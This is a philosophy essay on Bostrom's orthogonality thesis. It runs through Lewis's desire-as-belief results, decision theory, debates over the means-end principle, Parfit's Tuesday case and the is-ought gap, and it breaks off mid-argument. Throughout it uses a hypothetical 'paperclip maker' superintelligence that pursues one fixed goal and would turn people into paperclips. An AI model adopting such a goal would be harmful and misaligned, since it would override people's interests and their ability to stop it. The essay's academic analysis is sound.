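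1. Suppose the thesis is true, so that V(A) = C(A is good) whatever the agent has learned.
2. Learning that A is true does not change V(A).
3. So learning that A is true can't change the agent's credence that A is good. That is, C(A is good | A) = C(A is good).
4. Even if this equation holds now, the agent can learn something else that makes it false.
5. So the thesis can't hold for a rational agent that goes on learning.

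For step 4, suppose the department has voted and you haven't heard the result. You think the four possibilities below are equally likely. Then a friend whose judgment you trust completely tells you that if the department turned Meane down, it made a mistake. This rules out the last possibility.

| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| Meane got the job, and that is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
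| Meane got the job, and that is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane didn't get the job, and it would have been good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Meane didn't get the job, and it would not have been good | 1/4 | 0 |

Before your friend spoke, your credence that it would be good for Meane to get the job was 1/2, both unconditionally and given that Meane got it, so the equation in step 3 held. Afterwards, your unconditional credence is 2/3, but your credence given that Meane got the job is still 1/2.

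According to the thesis, you should now desire Meane's appointment to degree 2/3. If you then heard that Meane had got the job, the thesis would put your desire at 1/2. But hearing this shouldn't change how desirable the appointment is, so your desire would have to be both 2/3 and 1/2.

The proof makes the modest assumption that the agent gives some credence to all four possibilities. Williams (2010) remarks in *Counterfactual desire as belief* that the desire-as-belief thesis would already have failed if it worked only for agents who had completely ruled out one of these possibilities.

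As Hájek and Pettit point out, requiring only a rough match between desire and belief doesn't help, because the gap can be large. Suppose you had been nearly certain that the department rejected Meane, with a credence of 0.49 in each of the last two possibilities and 0.01 in each of the first two. Your friend's remark would raise your credence that the appointment would have been good from 1/2 to about 0.98, but the appointment's expected value would stay at 1/2. Dropping the numbers doesn't help either. According to *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), John Collins showed in 1988 that a version of the thesis without degrees conflicts with plausible rules for revising beliefs.

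### Whether expected value is the right measure

An expected value of 1/2 seems too low in that last example. If you were 98% sure that Meane should have got the job, you would presumably wish quite strongly that Meane had. Lewis's measure gives a lower value because it tracks how welcome the *news* would be. If you heard that Meane had got the job, your friend's remark about a rejection would no longer be of any use, and you would again think the appointment as likely to be bad as good.

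Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek used this difference in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997). They proved a stronger version of Lewis's result, then argued that Hume's opponents could escape it by adopting causal decision theory. *Supposition and Choice* describes the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory as a disagreement about how to revise one's beliefs when calculating expected value. Lewis's formula conditionalizes on A, as if the agent had learned it. A causal theorist instead supposes that A *were* true. One way to do this, called imaging, moves the credence in each possibility to the nearest possibility in which A is true.

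In the table, imaging moves the 1/3 probability from "Meane didn't get the job, and it would have been good" to "Meane got the job, and that is good". The expected value of the appointment becomes 2/3, which is your credence that it would be good. In the version where you were nearly certain of a rejection, both figures are 0.98. So these examples don't refute the thesis if desire follows the causal measure.

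Lewis accepted causal decision theory as a guide to what to do, but not as a measure of how desirable things are. Williams finds this separation odd, because an agent could then want something all things considered, have it entirely within its power, and still be rational to do the opposite. He also shows that causal decision theory does not always avoid the proof. On some popular versions, the same proof can be run for an agent who knows the objective chances, with chances in place of credences. Imaging does block the proof, but Williams thinks there are independent objections to imaging.

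Byrne and Hájek also suggested two replies that don't dispute Lewis's mathematics. Hume's opponents can say that Lewis refuted their view only for hyper-idealised agents, or that decision theory can't express their view at all. The first reply doesn't work for a superintelligence, though, since a superintelligence would presumably come closer to the ideal than people do.

### Whether learning that something is true changes its value

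*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* attacks step 2, and does so with the theory that Lewis himself was using, which comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. On its standard interpretation, the value of a statement is how much you would welcome learning that it is true. A statement that couldn't be false, such as "it will rain or it won't", is no news, so Jeffrey gave it a fixed value, usually zero. But once you are certain that you will survive the day, hearing that you will isn't news either. As your credence in something good approaches 1, its value therefore falls towards zero, and learning that A is true does change V(A). (Stefánsson, in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*, lists Jeffrey among those who nevertheless assumed something like step 2.)

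This reply may prove less than it seems to, because the change comes from where Jeffrey sets the zero point for desirability, and *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* accepts that the ranking of possible worlds needn't change. The paper also gives a different argument against the simple thesis. Two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard. You are about 90% sure that it would be good if Ann were saved, and the same for Bob. Saving both seems about twice as desirable as saving one, so the thesis would require a credence of about 1.8 that saving both would be good, and no credence can exceed 1. The problem arises because the simple thesis treats goodness as all or nothing.

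Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, defend the thesis by separating statements about plain facts from statements about value. If your opinions about what happened are independent of your opinions about what is good, and you only ever learn plain facts, then hearing that Meane got the job would never change your credence that this was good. The proof depends on such a change, so it would fail. Your friend's remark causes trouble for the thesis because it mixes fact and value.

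People often learn mixed information, as you do from your friend's remark. Bradley and List reply that step 2 is then no longer plausible. After the remark, hearing that Meane got the job lowers your credence that the appointment was good from 2/3 to 1/2, so it is natural for you to want that outcome less. They conclude that Lewis's argument works only where its premise about learning is implausible.

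Lewis had tried to preempt this in 1988. The possibilities he averages over are specific in every respect, including what is good in each of them. Changing your mind about what is good therefore changes how likely you think each possibility is, but not how much you value it. He imagines a case in which pain is the only good and everyone is about to suffer excruciating pain forever. He says he has to value that case highly, since the pain would be good in it, although he gives it almost no credence.

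This defence fits an agent that has always wanted whatever turns out to be good. It doesn't fit Roberta as Darwall described her, because the film led her to value some possibilities more than before. In Lewis's terms, u changed. His proof holds u fixed, so it can't show that her beliefs never change it. May's version of the story is also safe from the proof for a simpler reason. He never claimed that the strength of her new desire had to equal her confidence that helping was right.

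### Price's version and Lewis's answer

Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, replied to Lewis with a small amendment. According to Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, Price's version sets the desire for A equal to the credence that A is good *given that A is true*:

V(A) = C(A is good | A)

In the table, this is 1/2 both before and after your friend speaks, which is also the expected value. So the contradiction disappears.

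Lewis answered in 1996. As Campbell reconstructs it, Lewis argued that Price's view amounts to one he called Desire by Necessity. On that view there is a single statement G, roughly "something objectively good happens", and every rational agent desires A to the degree that it expects G if A is true:

V(A) = C(G | A)

Lewis called Desire by Necessity "a form of anti-Humeanism, sure enough, but not the right form". He wanted to refute people who think beliefs settle desires but allow that two rational agents with the same evidence might still want different things. Desire by Necessity doesn't allow this, because it holds that all rational agents ultimately want G. Lewis called it comparatively simple and unproblematic, and did not try to refute it.

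Desire by Necessity, however, would help Bostrom's critics, because if every rational agent had to want G, no rational agent could want only paperclips. The thesis resembles the view of Smith's desire-rationalist, who thinks that all fully rational beings share some final desires, and Lewis's theorem does not refute it. A later paper, *A triviality result for the "Desire by Necessity" thesis*, shows that the thesis can hold together with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases. This weakens the case for the thesis, but a defender can still reject one of the conditions.

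Campbell thinks Lewis's original argument fails too. He derives from the thesis that an agent's credence in "A is good" must equal its credence, given A, that a good state of affairs obtains. If so, "A is good" is a conditional claim, and Lewis was not entitled to treat it as independent of A, as he does in the table. Lewis could reply with his 1976 theorem, which seems to show that no statement's credence can always match a conditional credence in this way. Campbell answers that this would be a different argument and that the theorem is controversial. But if the theorem is correct, it would still refute the thesis, so Campbell's objection does little to defend it.

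Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, suggested replacing the thesis with the claim that a rational person desires things according to their expected goodness. He thinks both Humeans and their opponents should accept this claim, and that it is consistent with decision theory. It also handles the case of Ann and Bob, since saving two people can be better than saving one. If goodness is the same for everyone, the claim leads back to Desire by Necessity. If goodness instead reflects what the person already wants, as a Humean will prefer, the paperclip maker can satisfy the claim by thinking about paperclips.

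Hájek and Pettit avoid Lewis's result in another way, by letting what "A is good" expresses depend on the agent's beliefs and desires. Lewis's version of the thesis requires the sentence to express the same claim for every agent, whatever that agent believes and wants. If it instead means something like "I approve of A", it may express a different claim when your credences change, and your credence in the new claim could match the expected value exactly. Lewis foresaw this move and thought the victory too easy, because nothing would make the sentence a claim about what is *objectively* good. Hájek and Pettit reply that an easy victory still counts.

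This subjective sense of "good" would do little to refute Bostrom, however, because a machine that approves of paperclips would have a true belief, in this sense, that paperclips are good. Hájek and Pettit also discuss a less subjective version, in which goodness is the same for everybody but the right act is the one with the most expected goodness given the agent's own credences. An agent that always desired the right act in this sense couldn't be a paperclip maker. But this version again assumes that every rational agent wants the same good, and Hájek and Pettit don't argue for that assumption.

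### Why decision theory can't prove the orthogonality thesis

Take the formula for Desire by Necessity and replace G with P, "the universe contains a vast number of paperclips":

V(A) = C(P | A)

A paperclip maker of this kind values possibilities with a given number of paperclips at 1 and all others at 0, updates its credences by conditionalization, and chooses the plan with the greatest expected value. The mathematics is the same as for an agent that wants what is objectively good.

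Decision theory puts conditions on an agent's preferences. For example, an agent that prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water should prefer tea to water. Buchak's *Decision Theory* describes the core of the subject as theorems that connect rational preferences to functions with certain structural properties. Roughly, if an agent's preferences meet the conditions, there are credences and values for which the agent always prefers the option with the greater expected value. None of these conditions requires an agent to value happiness over paperclips, or anything over anything else, for its own sake.

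The standard theory of rational choice does not support the orthogonality thesis, even though it works with any basic values and engineers can build agents that follow it with a separate utility function. It works with any values because theorists set aside the question of which values are appropriate. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Decision Theory*, call it a minimal account of rationality for this reason. The theory's lack of limits on values is not evidence that any values are reasonable, just as the lack of grammar rules against false statements is not evidence that those statements are reasonable to believe.

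The theory does show that a paperclip maker need not be incoherent. A critic who calls it irrational must appeal to a requirement beyond coherence, and Kant's followers think there is one. Bostrom can worry less about such requirements, because an agent can meet the theory's standards for prediction and planning with paperclips as its only final goal.

But the theory takes an agent's basic values as given and doesn't describe where they came from or whether long reflection would change them. Modeling the agent with a fixed u assumes that its beliefs never change what it ultimately wants, which the motivating-belief objection denies.

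## Whether rationality covers ends or only means

Decision theory does not rule out a paperclip maker with consistent preferences. Many people would still say that the machine has good reason to stop, whether or not anything could motivate it to. That is a claim about normative reasons, which count in favour of acting, and the followers of Hume and Kant disagree about those as much as they do about motivation.

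### Reasons and the agent's own motives

*Internal and external reasons* (Bernard Williams, 1979) describes a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it actually contains petrol. It is natural to say that the man has no reason to mix the liquid with tonic and drink it, although he thinks he does. If he does drink it, we can explain why, and he acts rationally given his false belief. Williams concludes that a person's reasons depend on what he wants and on the facts, not on what he takes the facts to be.

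Williams calls a reason *internal* if a person has it only because it serves something in his own motivations, which can include loyalties, projects and patterns of emotion as well as desires. An *external* reason would apply to him whatever his motivations were. In Henry James's story "Owen Wingrave", Owen's family urge him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but he hates everything about military life. Suppose no amount of good thinking, starting from what he cares about, could lead him to want to enlist. His family would still insist that he has a reason to enlist, so they must mean an external one.

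Williams doubts that there are any external reasons. In outline, his argument runs:

1. If something is a reason to act, a person must be able to act *for* that reason.
2. An external reason applies to Owen even though he has no motivation to enlist. It could move him only if he came to believe in it and so gained a new motivation.
3. He would have to reach this belief by deliberating correctly. If his family's speeches merely swept him along, that wouldn't show that they were right.
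4. Deliberation has to start from motivations the person already has, and none of Owen's leads to the army.
5. So Owen has no such reason.

Step 4 is close to the strong Humean theory, so anyone who thinks Roberta reasoned from a belief alone to wanting to help the textile workers will reject that step. Finlay calls the argument "perplexingly weak" on the standard interpretations and thinks everyone has misunderstood it (*The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, 2009).

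Williams also has a challenge for his opponents that doesn't depend on step 4. If someone lacks a motive that we think he should have, we can call him cruel, selfish or imprudent. Calling him *irrational* is a more specific charge, and a critic who makes it needs to explain what has gone wrong in the person's thinking. Williams calls the charge "bluff" if it comes without such an explanation.

By this standard the paperclip maker is cruel but not irrational. However, Williams doesn't limit deliberation to finding means. It also includes working out what would make for an entertaining evening, how to fit several aims together, and which of two conflicting aims matters more. Imagining an outcome more vividly can create or destroy a desire for it. Williams sees no fixed boundary between rational thought and "inspiration and conversion". A superintelligence could presumably think for longer and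 imagine more vividly than any human, so it might arrive at aims nobody expected.

A machine whose only final goal is making paperclips has very few motivations to reason from. When a sick man denies any interest in his health, we may still tell him that he has a reason to take his medicine. Williams suggests that we are assuming that, at some level, he must want to be well. That is a sensible assumption about a human being, but we would have no grounds for a similar one about the machine.

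### What the means-end principle requires

Even people who think that no end is irrational usually agree that it is irrational not to take the means to one's ends. The philosopher John Broome imagines a man in a burning hotel who intends to live and knows that he can escape only through the open window, but who sits on the windowsill singing happily until the flames consume him. The man has no false beliefs, so his case is a problem for Hume's view that only a false judgment can make an action unreasonable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) points out.

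According to the encyclopedia, such people intend to do something, believe that they will do it only if they now intend to take a certain step, and yet don't intend to take that step. Each part of this description excludes harmless cases. A woman who intends to go to Alaska needn't intend to fly if she could go by sea. A dentist who knows that pulling a tooth will hurt needn't intend the pain, since the tooth will come out whether or not she intends the pain. A new doctoral student needn't yet intend to hand in the final paperwork, because she can trust herself to do it when the time comes.

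It is harder to say what people in this position ought to do. Suppose Rob intends to rob a bank and believes that he will manage it only if he intends to get a gun. One version of the principle is:

On the narrow-scope reading of the means-end requirement, if you intend an end and believe you will achieve it only if you intend the means, then you ought to intend the means.

This version implies that Rob ought to get a gun, so his wicked plan would give him a reason for a further wicked act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* calls this "bootstrapping". Way's *Instrumental Rationality* gives the natural response that if the means to one of your ends would be wicked or crazy, you ought not to take them.

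Broome avoids the problem by applying the "ought" to the whole combination:

On the wide-scope reading, you ought to see to it that if you intend an end and believe you will achieve it only if you intend the means, then you intend the means.

Let p stand for "Rob intends the robbery and believes he must intend to get a gun", q for "Rob intends to get a gun", and O for "it ought to be that". The two versions are then:

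Narrow: p → O(q)

Wide: O(p → q)

If Rob intends to commit the robbery, the narrow version implies that he ought to intend to get the gun. The wide version doesn't, because he can also satisfy it by giving up the robbery.

If Rob intends to rob a bank and believes he needs a gun to do it, he can satisfy Broome's principle by intending to get a gun, giving up the robbery, or dropping the belief that he needs a gun. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* describes this as an objection, because the principle treats all three options alike. If Rob convinces himself, without evidence, that he could rob the bank unarmed, he satisfies the principle just as well as if he had given up crime. Broome's defenders can reply that a different principle, about following the evidence, condemns Rob's change of belief. This seems fair, since no single principle has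 to cover every fault.

Ends that an agent can't give up pose a harder problem for Broome's principle. Suppose the paperclip maker can't abandon its goal and has overwhelming evidence that it needs factories. The only acceptable way left for it to satisfy the principle is to intend to build them. If agents ought to take every step necessary for doing what they ought to do, then the machine ought to build the factories, and its bad end has given it a reason to do so.

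Broome's defenders could deny that someone who ought to do something also ought to take every step necessary to do it. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter imagined a Professor Procrastinate, who ought to review a book. To do so he must accept the editor's invitation, but if he accepts, he almost certainly won't write the review. So perhaps he ought not to accept, even though he ought to write the review.

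### Korsgaard's challenge to Humeans

A Humean who accepts the means-end principle but rejects every other demand of practical reason has to explain why this one has authority. Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, observes that most philosophers consider the principle uncontroversial but have not said what it rests on. She argues that there can be no requirement to take the means to our ends unless there are also principles that direct us to adopt certain ends.

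Korsgaard's argument depends on what it is to have an end. Suppose a woman has decided to give up smoking but keeps buying cigarettes. If her end is simply whatever she most wants at the time, then buying cigarettes shows that she wanted to smoke more than she wanted to stop, and she has taken the right means to her end. On this view nobody could ever violate the means-end principle, and it wouldn't require anything. So an end must be something she can fail to pursue. Korsgaard writes that "willing an end just is committing yourself to realizing the end". She thinks that anyone who makes this commitment must see the end as good in some sense and think there is a reason to pursue it. Someone who denied that there were any reasons for ends would therefore have no ends for the principle to apply to.

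A Humean can reply that the smoker's ends needn't be set by whichever desire she acts on. Her wish to stop might show in other ways, such as regret after every packet, so she could have the end and still fail to take the means. Another objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia credits to R. Jay Wallace, is that people sometimes pursue an end without seeing anything good in it. The smoker might see nothing good in the cigarette she goes out to buy, yet it would still be irrational to set off and refuse to bring any money.

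Korsgaard also argues that someone who is always derailed by timidity, idleness or depression never really wills anything. There would be no agent, only a series of desires that took over in turn. But one lapse doesn't destroy anyone's agency, so this argument gives the smoker no reason to walk past the shop on any particular evening.

Hubin defends the Humean view in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* (2001). Critics like Korsgaard assume that Humeans are trying to say how people ought to act, without qualification, and ask where that "ought" could come from. Hubin thinks Humeans have the more modest aim of assessing actions from the agent's own point of view.

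If Korsgaard is right, it still doesn't follow that a paperclip-making machine is irrational. She has shown at most that anyone with an end must *regard* it as worth pursuing, and the machine might regard paperclips in that way. To show that it ought to care about people, she needs the further Kantian argument that morality binds every rational being. If the machine regards nothing as worth pursuing, her view implies that the means-end principle doesn't bind it, but it could still choose the most effective means.

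### Dreier's reply

James Dreier gives Humeans a reason to treat the means-end principle as special. Like Blackburn, he adapts Lewis Carroll's story of the tortoise. Suppose a man intends to stay dry and believes that he must take an umbrella, but never reasons from ends to means. Persuading him to adopt the further end of doing whatever means-end rationality requires wouldn't get him to take the umbrella, because he wouldn't take the means to that end either.

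Dreier infers that nobody could give this man a reason to do anything. You could still give a reason to someone who doesn't care about morality, for example by pointing out that kindness would win him friends. According to the encyclopedia, Dreier thinks that a person must accept means-end reasoning to be open to reasons at all, and concludes that "the only ultimate sort of reasons are instrumental reasons".

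The part about being open to reasons is persuasive, and it explains why someone might accept the means-end principle without accepting any principle about ends. But Dreier's conclusion doesn't follow. As the encyclopedia points out, even if nobody could have reasons without a disposition to take means to ends, that wouldn't settle which reasons people have. A person must be able to hear to heed a shouted warning, but the warning needn't be about hearing. Similarly, Carroll's tortoise can't learn from an argument, but the evidence might still give him a reason to believe the argument's conclusion.

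### Raz and Kolodny's doubts

Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny doubt that there is any real requirement to take the means to one's ends for Korsgaard or Dreier to explain. Raz thinks that people who don't take the means to their ends are functioning badly as agents, much as people who misjudge distances have poor eyesight. Functioning well is generally useful because it tends to bring people into line with their reasons, but they don't necessarily have a reason to function well on every occasion. For example, if a woman has an unalterable intention to kill her boss, there is nothing good about her pursuing it efficiently.

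Kolodny thinks requirements of rationality only seem to have authority over us. When you tell a smoker that it is irrational to keep buying cigarettes, you are pointing out that she already thinks she has reason to stop. The pressure she feels comes from that belief, which may be false.

The encyclopedia gives a case against this. An employee intends to kill her boss and knows that she ought to give up the intention. Instead, she decides to poison the office coffee, which she believes is the only way to do it. She is going against her own judgment about her reasons, yet she seems to have satisfied some requirement, since her plans now fit together. Kolodny could answer that she has only become more efficient, and that nobody has reason to want a poisoner to be efficient. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why she seems to have put something in order.

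If Raz and Kolodny are right, instrumentalists lose the only requirement of practical reason they accept. Kantians wouldn't gain much, because Korsgaard argued that the requirement to take the means to our ends depends on requirements to have certain ends. If there is no requirement to take the means, her argument loses its premise, and Kantians have to defend requirements on ends in some other way.

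Coherence may require more than taking the means to one's ends. The encyclopedia mentions that refusing to intend what you believe you ought to do also seems incoherent. If so, a superintelligence that concluded it ought to leave people alone but kept turning them into paperclips would be irrational, even without any assumption about which ends are good. But it could restore coherence by dropping that judgment. It might also never make the judgment, since it could know which acts people call wrong without concluding that it ought not to do them.

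### The man who doesn't care about Tuesdays

A famous example of an apparently irrational end comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagines a man who cares about how his future experiences will feel, except that he never cares about pain or pleasure on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone does. But on Monday he would choose agony the next day over the mildest pain on Wednesday.

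The man has no false beliefs about Tuesdays, and he can arrange his weeks very skilfully to get what he prefers, so an instrumentalist has nothing to criticise. Parfit thinks the preference is irrational, since the fact that a pain will come on a Tuesday is no reason to mind it less. Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about future reasons or the guise of caring*, discusses Parfit's broader complaint that subjectivists, who think our reasons depend on what we care about, can't account for our intuitions about reasons that concern the future.

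The philosopher Sharon Street defends the man. Richard Chappell summarises her defence in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post that goes on to attack it. Street distinguishes two ways of filling in the story:

- In one version, the man's preferences change at midnight. On Monday he plots to make sure that he suffers on Tuesday, and on Tuesday he tries to undo the plot. It is almost as if a different agent took over his body once a week.
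- In the other, he remains indifferent to Tuesday's pain even while he feels it. Street calls this man Indy. Perhaps because of some strange evolutionary history, he goes through regular periods of detachment that happen to fall on Tuesdays. During them he resembles a Buddhist monk who distances himself from the searing pain of hot coals. Once we picture him in detail, he no longer seems obviously irrational.

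Chappell objects that the real test is the man Parfit had in mind, whose preference is about Tuesdays as such, and that Indy isn't that man. Indy's pain feels different on Tuesdays, so he may only be avoiding suffering, as most people do. Locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday by noticing that he no longer cared about the pain.

To test whether Indy is really indifferent to Tuesdays, Chappell offers him a choice. A machine will give him either moderate suffering on Wednesday or intense suffering on Tuesday. On Tuesday, it would also make him think it is Wednesday, so that he couldn't detach himself from the suffering. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he isn't really indifferent to Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as ever.

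Chappell has a strong case that Indy is the wrong example, but his verdict on the right one is an intuition, as he acknowledges. Street could answer that our intuitions come from dealing with human beings, for whom agony matters whatever day it is. She uses the term "ideally coherent eccentrics" for agents whose strange values fit together perfectly. Another example is Allan Gibbard's imagined Caligula, who wants only to make other people suffer. Street thinks that if Caligula were coherent, he would have reason to torture people, because an agent's reasons depend on its own values, but that everyone else would still have excellent reasons to lock him up.

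On Street's view, the paperclip maker has strange but coherent values, like the man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays. Parfit thinks that man is irrational, but this verdict doesn't automatically extend to the paperclip maker. The man seems so irrational because he cares about his own pain and then makes an arbitrary exception. The paperclip maker needn't make any exceptions, because it never cared about pain. To show that it is irrational, Parfit needs the further claim that everyone has a reason to care about suffering, whatever else they care about.

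### The man who turns on radios

Warren Quinn's example is about whether desires give people reasons at all. As May describes it, a man turns on any radio he believes is off. He does this simply because the belief makes him want to, not because he is averse to silence.

On Smith's account, the man's disposition counts as a desire, and his action has a motivating reason. But May thinks that these states don't make sense of the action, because they don't show anything he saw in its favour. If that is right, merely being disposed to bring something about doesn't give anyone a reason to do it. Esterhazy (2013), in *Reasons for Action*, objects similarly to what he calls "low-brow" desires, which needn't involve seeing the thing desired as good. He argues that they can't support the Humean claim that our desires make our conduct rational.

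A Humean could use Street's method here and ask for more details about the radio man. If he felt relief whenever a radio came on and unease while it was off, he would seem eccentric, but we could understand why he turned radios on. If he felt nothing and was as puzzled by his behaviour as we are, we would naturally say he had a compulsion, and Humeans needn't claim that compulsions give people reasons. On Sinhababu's account, desires bring pleasure and direct attention, so he could say that the radio man doesn't have a desire in the ordinary sense.

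Depending on how engineers build it, the paperclip maker could be like the radio man on a vast scale. A machine that only ranked plans by how many paperclips they would produce might have nothing like relief, unease or a sense that paperclips are worth having. Quinn's followers would say that such a machine has no reason to make any paperclips, and a Humean with a richer account of desire than Smith's might have to agree.

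### Why Bostrom speaks of intelligence

Bostrom quotes Parfit's example but takes no stand on whether Parfit is right. Bostrom's argument requires only that the man need not be unintelligent. The man could be superb at prediction and planning even if he were not as sensitive to "objective reason" as some philosophers think a fully rational agent must be.

His narrow definition of intelligence also lets him avoid deciding between Korsgaard, Dreier and Raz, because a machine can be skilled at finding means without being required to use that skill. For example, a chess program finds strong moves although it has no obligation to win.

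The orthogonality thesis doesn't address whether an intelligent agent with a given final goal is reasonable. It therefore doesn't imply that all final goals are equally sensible, or that reason can't criticise ends.

Someone who expects a superintelligence to be good may also be thinking of wisdom, which includes knowing what is worth wanting. Bostrom's thesis doesn't contradict this person, because by intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. To show that the expectation is mistaken, he would have to argue that the machines people actually build could have this skill without wisdom, and the thesis establishes only that some possible machine could.

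Whether the paperclip maker is making a mistake also matters to the people in its way. If Kant's followers are right, some argument ought to convince it, although it might not be built to respond to such arguments. If Williams is right, there may be no such argument, and people would have to bargain with the machine or stop it. The orthogonality thesis is consistent with both possibilities.

Bostrom's definition helps him only if skill at planning can exist without sensitivity to reasons for having one end rather than another. Some will doubt this, because a superintelligence would have to be extremely sensitive to reasons for *belief*, and they may see no grounds for thinking that sensitivity to reasons for ends is a separate ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes one possible ground, which is that reasons for belief show that a belief is likely to be true, whereas reasons for action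 show that an act would realise one's desires, or would promote or respect something of value. A mind could be expert at the first kind without responding to the second.

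## Whether values can be inferred from facts

A superintelligence would be extremely good at working out what is true, so if the facts implied that nobody ought to turn people into paperclips, it would presumably work that out. The first step of the motivating-belief objection would then be easy to defend. But many philosophers think Hume showed, in a single paragraph of the *Treatise*, that facts alone cannot imply what anyone ought to do.

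### Hume's paragraph

Hume's paragraph on "is" and "ought" ends the section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* in which he argues that reason alone can't tell us right from wrong. He complains that every moral writer he has read starts by proving that God exists or describing how people behave, using "is" and "is not", and then suddenly uses "ought" or "ought not" in every sentence. Hume thinks this "ought" expresses a new relation. He asks writers to explain it and to give a reason for what seems "altogether inconceivable", namely how anyone could deduce it from entirely different relations.

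Philosophers disagree about what Hume meant in his passage on "is" and "ought". According to Cohon's article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the dominant reading in the twentieth century was that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from purely factual premises, which R. M. Hare and others called "Hume's Law". Some readers go further and think Hume denied that moral judgments state facts at all. Others think he denied only that anyone could strictly demonstrate a moral conclusion, so evidence could still make one probable. On another reading, people need feelings of approval and disapproval to discover virtue and vice, but once they have these ideas they can reason from the facts to particular moral conclusions. According to Portela's *Hume e o is-ought problem*, Alasdair MacIntyre thought that Hume was asking moralists to take the step from "is" to "ought" properly, not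 forbidding it.

Pigden, in *Hume on Motivation and Virtue*, reads Hume's paragraph on "is" and "ought" as a point about logic. Logicians in Hume's day held that a valid argument contains its conclusion in its premises, so an "ought" can appear in the conclusion only if the premises include one. This seems the most likely reading, because Hume doesn't treat morality as cut off from facts. Just before the paragraph, he asks readers to look for the vice in a wilful murder. He says they will find only motives, passions and thoughts until they look into themselves and find a feeling of disapproval. Hume calls this feeling a matter of fact, though one we feel rather than reason our way to. He later defines virtue as whatever quality of mind gives a spectator a pleasing feeling of approval. Given that definition, facts about what spectators approve of imply conclusions about virtue.

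Pigden also separates the paragraph from Hume's argument that morality moves people and reason doesn't, so one could fail without the other.

### Prior's tea drinkers

Taken literally, Hume's Law is false. The logician Arthur Prior showed this in 1960 with arguments that rely on the word "or". "A or B" is true whenever A is true, so anyone who accepts A can validly conclude "A or B", whatever B says. Pigden (2025), in *Barriers to Entailment*, a review of a book by the logician Gillian Russell, sets out one of Prior's examples as a pair of arguments:

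- The English drink tea. So either the English drink tea or every New Zealander ought to be shot.
- The English don't drink tea. Either they drink tea or every New Zealander ought to be shot. So every New Zealander ought to be shot.

Both arguments are valid. If the "either … or" sentence is a moral claim, one argument deduces a moral claim from a fact about tea. If it isn't, the other deduces from two non-moral premises that New Zealanders ought to be shot. Hume's Law fails in both cases.

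Prior's inference doesn't help anyone find out what they ought to do. A person who believes the "either … or" sentence only because the English drink tea would have to give it up on learning that the English don't. But it is surprisingly hard to state a version of Hume's law that Prior's arguments don't refute, and three philosophers have proved different versions.

In Pigden's own version, if a word appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in its premises, it can be replaced with any other word of the same grammatical type and the argument will still be valid. The fact about tea implies equally well that either the English drink tea or every New Zealander is a *hedgehog*. So nobody can deduce a substantial "ought" from an "is", just as nobody can deduce anything substantial about hedgehogs from premises that don't mention them. The proof doesn't cover logical words such as "or"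 and "all", so Pigden has to deny that "ought" is a logical word.

Gerhard Schurz accepts that there may be a logic of "ought". He proved that when an "ought" appears only in the conclusion of a valid deduction, whatever it applies to can be replaced with anything else without making the deduction invalid. For example, someone who deduces from the fact that the English drink tea that either the English drink tea or New Zealanders ought to be shot could just as well deduce that either the English drink tea or New Zealanders ought to be pampered. The proof works only if the logic contains no principles connecting what ought to be with what is, such as the familiar principle that people ought to do only what they can do.

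### Russell's barrier

Russell allows such principles in *How to Prove Hume's Law*. Her proof uses a set of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. One is the actual world, and some are "superb", meaning everything in them is as it ought to be. "People ought to keep their promises" is true if people keep their promises in all the superb worlds.

Now suppose that different worlds had been superb, and that everything else stayed the same. This could make "People ought to keep their promises" false, but it couldn't affect "The English drink tea". Russell calls a statement normative if some change of this kind could turn it from true to false. Her theorem then says:

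Premises that aren't normative never imply a normative conclusion, unless the truth of the premises guarantees the conclusion whichever worlds are superb.

To prove this, suppose the premises are true and some change in which worlds are superb would make the conclusion false. The premises aren't normative, so they would still be true after the change. The premises can therefore be true while the conclusion is false, so the argument isn't valid.

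Prior's first argument falls under the exception because, if the English drink tea, its "either … or" conclusion is true no matter which worlds are superb. The premises of his other argument, taken together, are already normative.

The exception also covers arguments that don't depend on "or". If Smith can't lift a car, it follows that he has no obligation to lift it. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, pointed out that "A is necessary" implies "A is obligatory", because something true in every possible world is true in the superb ones. These conclusions are useless as moral guidance, since they only require people to do what they can't avoid or excuse them from what they can't do.

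When the premises aren't normative, the exception holds for every valid argument and for no invalid one, so the theorem can't show by itself that any particular argument fails. It does describe the arguments that succeed. Facts imply that something ought to be done only if, given those facts, it ought to be done on every possible standard. "Nobody ought to turn people into paperclips" doesn't pass this test, because it would be false if the superb worlds were the ones with the most paperclips. So the paperclip maker could know every ordinary fact and reason flawlessly without being able to deduce this claim.

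### Searle's promise

Searle (1964) thought he could deduce an "ought" from facts about what people say. In *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, he gave this argument:

1. Jones told Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. So Jones made Smith a promise.
3. So he took on an obligation to hand over the money.
4. So he now has that obligation.
5. So he ought to pay.

Searle fills the gaps with further premises. Step 2 follows from step 1 only if Jones was speaking seriously, knew English, wasn't acting in a play, and so on, which are all ordinary facts. Searle thinks step 3 follows because promising *is* placing oneself under an obligation, and that the later steps follow if other things are equal.

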